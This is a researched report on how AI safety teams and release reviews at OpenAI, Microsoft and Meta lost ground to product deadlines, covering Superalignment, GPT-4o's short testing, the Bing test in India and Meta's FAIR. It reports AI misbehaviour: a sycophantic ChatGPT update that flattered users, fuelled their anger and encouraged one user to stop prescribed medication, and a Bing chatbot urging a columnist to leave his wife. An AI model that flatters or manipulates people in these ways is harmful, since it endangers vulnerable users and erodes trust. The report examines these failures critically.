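In December 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues on the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of how people might train a model more capable than themselves. Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. They trained a model at about the level of GPT-2 on a set of language tasks, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

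GPT-4 did better than its weak teacher. When the researchers also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's, it performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5 on those tasks. It still did worse than GPT-4 trained on correct labels, and the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The paper acknowledged that the comparison with people also has a weakness, because future models will have been trained on so much human writing that they may easily copy human errors, whereas GPT-4 was less likely to copy a small model's errors.

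OpenAI released the code and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems. Five months later it closed the team. Leike moved to Anthropic the same month and said his new group would continue the work on weak-to-strong generalisation.

### The computing power that did not arrive

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with Superalignment who said that OpenAI never gave the team anything close to the promised share. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who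 made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's questions.

Five sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, lost his board seat and never returned to work. He had been the only team member with enough standing to argue successfully for chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

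Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had probably lost an argument over resources. But they also had reason to keep quiet, since they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Their account of the refused requests is specific, and Leike publicly supported the general complaint. The account is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027 and the wording allowed OpenAI to deliver most of the computing power late. Still, chips that arrived in the final year would be of little use to a team that had to solve the problem by the end of it.

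### Leike leaves and OpenAI replies

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security and monitoring.

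OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of its long-term safety team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. It said it was integrating their work more deeply with its research teams, a change that had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

Altman wrote that Leike was right that there was "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then signed a longer reply. They said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns, and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean far more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. Altman and Brockman did not explain what had happened to the 20 percent.

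In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share of its computing power went to safety research (US Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20 percent for safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He wrote that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company, and Altman repeated this on X the next day. Kwon gave no figure for what OpenAI had allocated so far.

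This is only partly consistent with the original announcement. OpenAI had expected many teams to contribute, but specifically to superintelligence alignment. If the pledge covers all safety work, a filter that stops ChatGPT from explaining how to pick a lock might count towards it. The wider version is much easier to keep, because OpenAI would have been doing much of that work anyway.

Many of the people best placed to argue the point had left by then. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, estimated that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had gone by August 2024, and that the number working on long-term AI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 (Fortune, 2024). John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment after Leike, left for Anthropic that month. Sutskever had founded Safe Superintelligence. He said in an October 2025 deposition that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new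 company better (Calcalist). The shortage of chips may therefore not have been his main reason for leaving.

### AGI Readiness and Preparedness

The AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. Its staff worked on questions such as how to govern AI agents and what would happen if a few companies controlled most of the technology. Brundage resigned in October 2024, writing that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready. One reason he gave for leaving was that OpenAI limited what he could publish. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and everyone else to other teams.

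Rosie Campbell, who worked for Brundage, later testified about this in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The company offered the team's members a chance to find other jobs there, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and the jury sided with OpenAI. Still, her testimony suggests that a company can lose a team's research programme even if it keeps most of the team's people, which reports of staff being "reassigned" can obscure.

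Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, gave an opposing account in the same trial. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that other teams did some of Superalignment's and AGI Readiness's research, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. His total included people who wrote rules for models' behaviour and investigated misuse. The figure suggests that OpenAI had not given up on safety, but it doesn't show how many of the 200 were working on the problem that Superalignment had been given four years to solve.

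Preparedness lasted longer but kept changing leaders. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on reasoning. The company called this a "bigger role", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the job looked much less prominent. A former senior employee told the newsletter Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in early 2025 to become an intern on one of OpenAI's health care teams.

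By then OpenAI had spread the work of Preparedness over several teams and put the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair would change every year, in charge of all safety governance. The head of preparedness role had moved into Safety Systems by December 2025, according to a job listing that SiliconANGLE covered. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database.

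### What Mission Alignment did

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam led the team, which had six or seven employees. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the employees to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that a spokesperson said they would do similar work in their new roles and described the change as routine for a fast-growing company.

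This team did not replace Superalignment, although its name and timing suggest that it did. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it "Superalignment's successor". Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (TechCrunch, 2026) described its task as keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistently aligned with human values. Çıtak's article combines descriptions of a team that explained OpenAI's goals and a team that made models follow human intent in high-stakes situations.

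The better evidence supports the first description. Platformer, which broke the story, reported that the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Data Phoenix adds that the team helped explain that mission to employees and the public, and was supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with it. TechCrunch seems to have changed its account, because the website Ftrain quotes the same story with a different opening, in which the team was "designed to communicate the company's mission".

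Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weak evidence about the state of OpenAI's technical safety research. It matters more for the company's internal debate, since part of the team's job was to notice when OpenAI's conduct departed from its stated purpose. But the team had only seven people, depended on the chief executive's support and could not have forced a change. There is no public example of a decision it altered.

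### Testing the case for a separate team

After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, critics argued, in Axios's summary, that a dedicated team is the best way to make sure safety work gets resources and is represented when decisions are made. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all spread safety or responsibility staff across their companies, arguing that the work should happen everywhere rather than in a separate team.

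OpenAI's record best supports the argument that separate teams help researchers focus. Superalignment worked on a problem that no product needed solved that year, and published a new way to study it within five months. When the team closed, OpenAI's leaders put more weight on testing the models they were about to release.

Whether that was a mistake depends on how AI develops. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that progress is continuous, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If so, working closely with today's models may be more useful than having a separate team think about distant ones. Superalignment's founders expected a break when people could no longer judge a model's work. A method that depends on human judgement could pass every test before that point and fail after it. Weak-to-strong generalisation was an attempt to get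 some evidence about the break from existing models, which suggests that a long-term team can still work closely with current systems.

The argument for a protected budget was never properly tested, because Superalignment didn't have one. The team had its own members and goals but little independence, because the managers who refused its requests also had to find chips for the rest of OpenAI's research. The shuttle programme's safety staff were in a similar position, since they depended on the programme for money.

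The separate teams had mixed success in giving safety staff a voice. Superalignment had an unusually strong advocate in Sutskever, a co-founder who sat on the board, but it lost influence when he did. Preparedness had a formal route to the company's leaders through the Safety Advisory Group, which survived two changes of leadership. Neither arrangement guaranteed that staff could speak to the public. Brundage left partly to publish more freely, and OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares, until Vox exposed the practice in May 2024. Altman said he had not known about the provision on shares and that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares.

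Some of these problems came from keeping the safety teams separate. A small team with its own name is easy to close when its leaders leave, and other teams see its requests for chips as taking away from their own work. If the safety researchers had belonged to a team that trained OpenAI's main models, they might have run some of their experiments on chips already set aside for that training. A former employee also told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

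Moving the researchers into another department would not have fixed the problems behind the missing computing power. OpenAI had not said how to measure the promised 20 percent or when it was due, and the team could appeal only to the executives who were refusing its requests. One advantage of a separate team was that reporters could compare the public promise with what the team had received. Outsiders lost that comparison once OpenAI applied the pledge to safety work across the company.

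An enforceable promise would have stated an amount of computing power for each quarter and defined which work counted toward it. It would also have let someone outside research management check the figures and report a shortfall to the board. The same terms could protect safety researchers in a merged department just as well. Those researchers may need the protection more, because outsiders can't see when a merged department gives long-term work fewer chips.

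## Release decisions under product deadlines, 2022–2025

Safety staff at OpenAI competed with researchers for chips and with product teams for time. Three releases between 2022 and 2025 show that product teams tended to win the competition for time, even though each model was supposed to be checked first. Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 on the public in India, OpenAI launched GPT-4o after about a week of safety tests, and OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

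### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company can release a new model to the public. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They had established the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels above which a model needed a review before its first release or its use in a product. For each review, staff documented which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model as it worked inside the product.

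In June 2024 The New York Times reported that, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

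Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. The claim looked weak at that point. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that it was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that it rested on what some employees believed.

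In August 2024, two members of the US Congress wrote to Altman that Microsoft had reversed its denial and admitted using an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety review (Warren and Trahan, 2024). A company has little reason to admit this if it isn't true, so it is fairly certain that the unapproved test happened. The claim that the board did nothing afterwards still depends on Kokotajlo's account.

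Microsoft may not have thought of the test as a release. Companies that run search engines constantly try new versions on a small share of users, and their engineers see this as a way to find out whether something is ready. Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, said in February 2023 that a company has to "get it out and test it with people", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. To a safety reviewer, though, the review is meant to prevent the public from talking to an unreviewed model. Microsoft's 2023 paper tied the review to a model's capability and made no exception for small audiences, so by that standard the Indian test needed approval.

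The test in India also produced reports of strange behaviour that could have served as a warning. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft launched the new Bing, its chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. If the board had studied the reports from India, it might have asked for that limit before the launch.

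OpenAI's directors seem to have known little about this. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, Altman did not tell them about the Indian test. In the winter of 2022 he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

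Murati described a similar episode in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. When asked whether she believed him, she said no. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer made much the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati now runs a competing company, but she testified under oath. The jury's verdict for OpenAI doesn't settle whether Altman told Murati the truth, because Musk was suing over the company's non-profit mission.

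David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance, told the jury that directors could not accept a skipped safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had hired him, but his point seems right because nobody knows beforehand which unreviewed models are safe. The joint board could refuse only the models brought to it, and the people who decided whether to bring a model also wanted to launch it.

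### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's three unnamed sources said.

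A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously for OpenAI, confirmed that the tests took one week and said that this was enough to complete them, though the timing had been "squeezed". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but recognised that the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future. Many employees had expected the model to pass, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

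The Preparedness team had anticipated the problem. In April its representative spoke to Murati and other leaders, who agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team practised for weeks, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

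The fallback was a good idea because OpenAI could reject the new version if the results were bad and still launch. But it would help only if something alarming appeared within the week and reviewers who were short of time recognised it. As described, the plan did not cover a result that was unclear and needed another week's work.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days to finish testing in the nine days they had. Their first results, from incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough. After the launch, according to the Journal's sources, a further analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In the system card it published in August 2024, OpenAI graded persuasion as a medium risk, which was low enough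 for release. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by then, or people inside the company may have disagreed about the measurement.

Leike resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch, but his disagreement with OpenAI's leaders had begun long before.

### Shorter tests and more automation

A week was short by OpenAI's earlier standards. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported that the company had hired 50 academics and other experts to attack GPT-4 over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent.

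In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models. Some testers had less than a week before the planned release of o3, a reasoning model. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

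That year, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before the release it was asked about was more than two weeks but no more than three. This is compatible with the Financial Times story, since other evaluators could have had much less. OpenAI also said that outside testers received the final launch candidates of o3 as well as earlier versions. Testing the final candidates matters because later training can add abilities that an early test would miss.

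Most of the OpenAI testers Sherwood News interviewed in 2024 thought that the company took safety seriously and that the process was robust. Their view is useful evidence, but they gave it before the shortest reported testing period, and a tester sees only part of the process.

Automation suits some tests. A computer can ask a model 10,000 questions about pathogens overnight, and taking a month to do it would add nothing. But an automated test measures only what its designers thought to measure. White found his compound by trying things out, and the person who told the Financial Times about the two-month delay described similar work. OpenAI may have lost little by shortening the schedule if it saved time on repetitive tests and spent some of that time on exploration, but it published no breakdown that would show whether it did.

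The amount of testing also depended on which releases the rules covered. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's framework focuses on releases that could plausibly reach a new capability threshold, and the version published that month excluded persuasion-related abuses. A change to ChatGPT's personality was therefore unlikely to be tested under the framework.

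### The update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, about two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o. It was markedly more sycophantic, meaning more prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. As well as praising them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

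A week later OpenAI published an unusually frank account of its decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores ChatGPT's answers on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For the new version, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had been limiting flattery.

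An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main measure and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main measure counts for 90 percent of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for 60 percent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever user ratings count for more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

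OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks.

| Check | What OpenAI reported | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good | Favoured launch |
| Safety evaluations | No failure mentioned; they dealt mostly with malicious users | Could block a launch |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Treated as subjective |
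| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it | Decided the matter |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process | None |

The experts had talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and OpenAI said that sycophancy was not explicitly a subject of the sessions. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was part of the launch process. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but in Schein's terms this was a stated value without a visible practice to support it.

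Managers therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experienced people felt uneasy. OpenAI says they launched it because the users who tried it had responded well, and describes that decision as "the wrong call".

### Why the user data won

The trial produced a number that favoured launching, and it came from the people the product was for. The testers had only an impression, with no scale for rating how serious it was. A manager who blocks an update on an impression gives up a gain that everyone can see, and if the decision was right, nobody finds out, because nothing bad happens. The same manager could defend a launch by pointing to good numbers, even if things went wrong.

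A bigger trial would not necessarily have helped. People who enjoy flattery press the thumbs-up button, so flattery raised the measure that needed to reveal it. Serious harm may also be too rare for a trial to catch. Suppose the update led one user in 100,000 into a dangerous conversation. A trial with 50,000 people would probably include no such case, but there would be 5,000 among 500 million weekly users.

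The earlier releases had the same imbalance. Microsoft could learn how real people used the new Bing, and OpenAI had a launch date for GPT-4o and wanted to release it before a rival's conference. Safety staff could argue for delay only by pointing to a possible fault they had not yet had time to find.

Testers' objections should not always block a release. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and experienced testers must sometimes dislike a change that turns out to be harmless. If any doubt could stop an update, few would be released, and some of the blocked updates would have made the model safer. But OpenAI had no rule, agreed before the results came in, for what to do when testers and user data disagreed. It had rules agreed in advance for weapons and cyberattacks, while its tests for deception and for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) mostly tracked progress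 and did not directly block launches. In practice, the worried testers had to prove that the update was harmful, much as NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia was unsafe.

### Withdrawal and new launch rules

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday the model's flattery was clearly a problem. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce it quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

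That is fast, but the repair corrected only the model's behaviour. It did not undo the consequences for anyone who had quit a job or stopped a course of medication that weekend because the model's responses encouraged it.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even small updates; it had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle. The most important change was that OpenAI would formally treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (an A/B test compares two versions on different users).

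This rule directly addresses the failure, because under it the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. But somebody must still decide how much unease is enough to stop a release. OpenAI named no threshold, and it named nobody outside the launch team with the power to insist that a release be stopped. It tried to narrow this gap with its stage reviews in 2026. A written rule does at least require a manager who overrides the testers to say so.

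### Harm, and renewed pressure

In June 2025 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on people who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had encouraged one of them, an accountant in New York, to stop taking prescribed medication and see less of other people. Her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which set out to document the harms from sycophancy and compare OpenAI's statements with its actions. In November Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

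The withdrawn update can't have caused most of this, because it was in general use for only a few days. The accountant's crisis came in May, after OpenAI had restored the earlier version. A count of cases also can't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. Still, the cases suggest that other versions shared the April update's fault in a milder form, and that a rollback could not fix it.

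OpenAI had written that testers found the model slightly off, but the Times's November article described a more specific concern. According to the Times, members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's behaviour had recognised before the launch that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The trial had shown that people were more likely to come back to the new version daily. If the Times's sources are right, staff had already identified the problem but had no measure of it to weigh against daily use.

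In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. The New York Times reported that in October Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

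## Meta moves its open research lab towards products, 2023–2026

Product teams also gained power at Meta, but there they clashed with researchers mainly over openness. The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun founded Meta's research lab, FAIR, in December 2013, and its researchers published almost freely for most of the next decade. From 2023 Meta moved the lab closer to its product teams, and LeCun left at the end of 2025.

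### FAIR and the generative AI group

FAIR, whose initials now stand for Fundamental AI Research, operated like an academic lab inside a company, according to Sherwood News. Its researchers created PyTorch, software that much of the field uses to build neural networks, and DINO, a model that analyses images. Meta made such work freely available, at least in part, according to heise online. FAIR was also quick to let the public try its work. In November 2022 it put online a demonstration of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, but withdrew it three days later after users showed that it produced convincing nonsense. At the time, Google was still limiting its language model LaMDA to small groups.

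Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that the company could release its models openly without hurting its revenue because it didn't make its money by selling access to them.

In February 2023 FAIR offered its first LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Days after the launch, Zuckerberg announced a separate product group for generative AI, which would report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. That group released Llama 2 in July, free for most companies. More than half the researchers named on the first Llama paper left Meta within months of its publication, according to Fortune (2025). The Information reported in 2023 that FAIR teams working on rival language models had feuded over scarce computing power. The same scarcity later led Google to pool its chips for Gemini.

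In January 2024 Zuckerberg told The Verge that he was moving FAIR into the same part of the company as the generative AI group, so that its discoveries would reach users more directly. FAIR kept its own head, Joelle Pineau, but Cox, a product executive, now had authority over both groups. LeCun reported to Cox until the next reorganisation, according to Storyboard18.

Former employees told Fortune in early 2025 that FAIR was "dying a slow death" because Meta favoured its commercial teams. LeCun disagreed, calling it more of a new beginning in which FAIR would focus on long-term goals. Pineau announced in April 2025 that she was stepping down (Associated Press, *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach*, 2025).

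### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Trouble in the product group led to the next change. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and the version Meta entered in a popular chatbot ranking differed from the one it released. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" its results "a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) puts it more mildly, saying Zuckerberg was worried because Meta's existing AI work wasn't leading to breakthroughs or better performance.

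In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Meta also began offering recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained. The division would combine "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" with a new lab to develop the next generation of models.

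In August Wang divided MSL into four groups. ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* and Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* use Wang's leaked memo to describe them.

| Group | Leaders | Work |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab ("to be determined") | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's largest models |
| FAIR | Rob Fergus, with LeCun as chief scientist | Long-term research |
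| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Putting models into Meta's services |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani and Amir Frenkel | Chips and data centres |

Wang admitted that reorganisations can be disruptive, but told staff that this one would bring "more velocity over the long term", Fortune (2025) reported. *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes the memo as saying that FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL", with TBD Lab building many of FAIR's ideas into larger training runs. FAIR researchers could still start their own projects, but the importance of those projects to Meta would now depend partly on whether another team adopted them.

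### Permission to publish

That autumn Meta began requiring an additional review of FAIR's research before publication. Two people familiar with the change told The Information about it, and six people said some FAIR members saw it as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pushing the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Google had tightened its own rules for much the same reason.

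A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as heise online reported. Both sides could be right, since an extra review can delay a paper or remove its most useful details without preventing its publication. A review for confidential product plans would have little effect on FAIR, but a review for anything useful to a rival could delay or weaken its best work.

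LeCun was so bothered by the changes that in September he talked with colleagues about whether to quit as FAIR's chief scientist, two people told The Information. Another reason was the appointment of Shengjia Zhao, who had worked at OpenAI, as chief scientist of the whole division, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*.

### Job cuts and LeCun's departure

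On 22 October 2025 Axios reported that Meta was cutting roughly 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. Wang told staff in a memo that in a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". This is plausible, because a group of ten people has only 45 possible pairs, compared with 1,225 in a group of 50.

But size doesn't explain which groups shrank. The cuts affected FAIR, product and infrastructure, and fell disproportionately on FAIR, according to Storyboard18. TBD Lab lost nobody and kept hiring. Meta wasn't short of money either, as it planned to invest $72 billion in AI that year, according to Fortune (2025). Wang expected most of the affected people to find other jobs at Meta, but their research could still end, as at OpenAI.

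According to Channels TV (2025), LeCun announced on 19 November that he would leave Meta at the end of the year, after 12 years there, to start a company. Bloomberg reported in *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) that Meta planned to partner with the new company.

LeCun might have left even with more freedom to publish. He had long argued that large language models would never be enough for real intelligence, and Meta was betting on them. He also now reported to Wang, and he told the Financial Times that Wang was inexperienced in research and that a researcher like himself should not be told what to do.

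### Who checks the risks

Meta kept much of its safety work close to its products. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the generative AI group. In an August 2025 memo, Wang put a team called "Trust" under Friedman, who ran products.

Staff had to approve new features for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in a separate review before launch. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and requirements, then confirm for itself that it had met them. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

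Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on Facebook's public policy staff, thought automation could reduce duplicated work if people kept checking it.

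Automation makes sense for routine changes, such as those to a settings page. Its weak point is the questionnaire, because the software can assess only what the team enters, and a team won't enter a risk it hasn't noticed. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board had a similar weakness.

In October 2025, in the same week as the MSL cuts, Meta's chief privacy officer, Michel Protti, told employees that automation would allow a smaller risk team. More than 100 people lost their jobs, most of them reviewers of privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on The New York Times. These cuts are therefore weak evidence about Meta's research on dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

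They matter more for features like one Meta launched in July 2026, which let people use AI to alter photos that others had posted publicly on Instagram. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta didn't require the owners' explicit permission and that many users were outraged. An experienced privacy reviewer would probably have raised the issue, though outsiders can't tell whether one did.

In April 2026, Meta updated its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks from frontier models: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model a risk level before Meta adds safeguards. Once the safeguards are in place, one of the two officials decides whether to approve the model, demand changes or order more tests. The framework also requires the chief AI officer to approve deployment.

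The director works under the chief AI officer, who must provide "sufficient" staff, money and computing power, though the framework gives no amounts. When Meta adopted these rules, the chief AI officer was Wang, whose job was also to make Meta's models competitive. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme in the same way. Internal complaints about breaches of the framework go to the chief AI officer, the director and a separate governance office.

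There are some outside checks. Meta's board oversees compliance, the governance office examines risk practices, and every launch must pass a company-wide risk review. But that review seems to be the one Meta had been automating.

If a model is likely to be more capable than earlier ones in a catastrophic risk area, Meta must do a preliminary assessment before testing it on a small share of users. This rule is an improvement on what happened with Bing in India.

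Meta also tried to add safety expertise by hiring staff in June 2026 from Virtue AI, a safety start-up that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, but by early October it was letting them go. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that a spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The episode is hard to interpret because "work styles" could cover anything from office hours to how much testing a launch needs. Still, three months is too short for a new safety team to have changed much.

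### Closed models, then open ones

MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 and kept the weights private. The decision worried developers who had built on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*. By July Meta was offering developers access to a newer version through its own service, which weakened Zuckerberg's commercial argument for giving models away.

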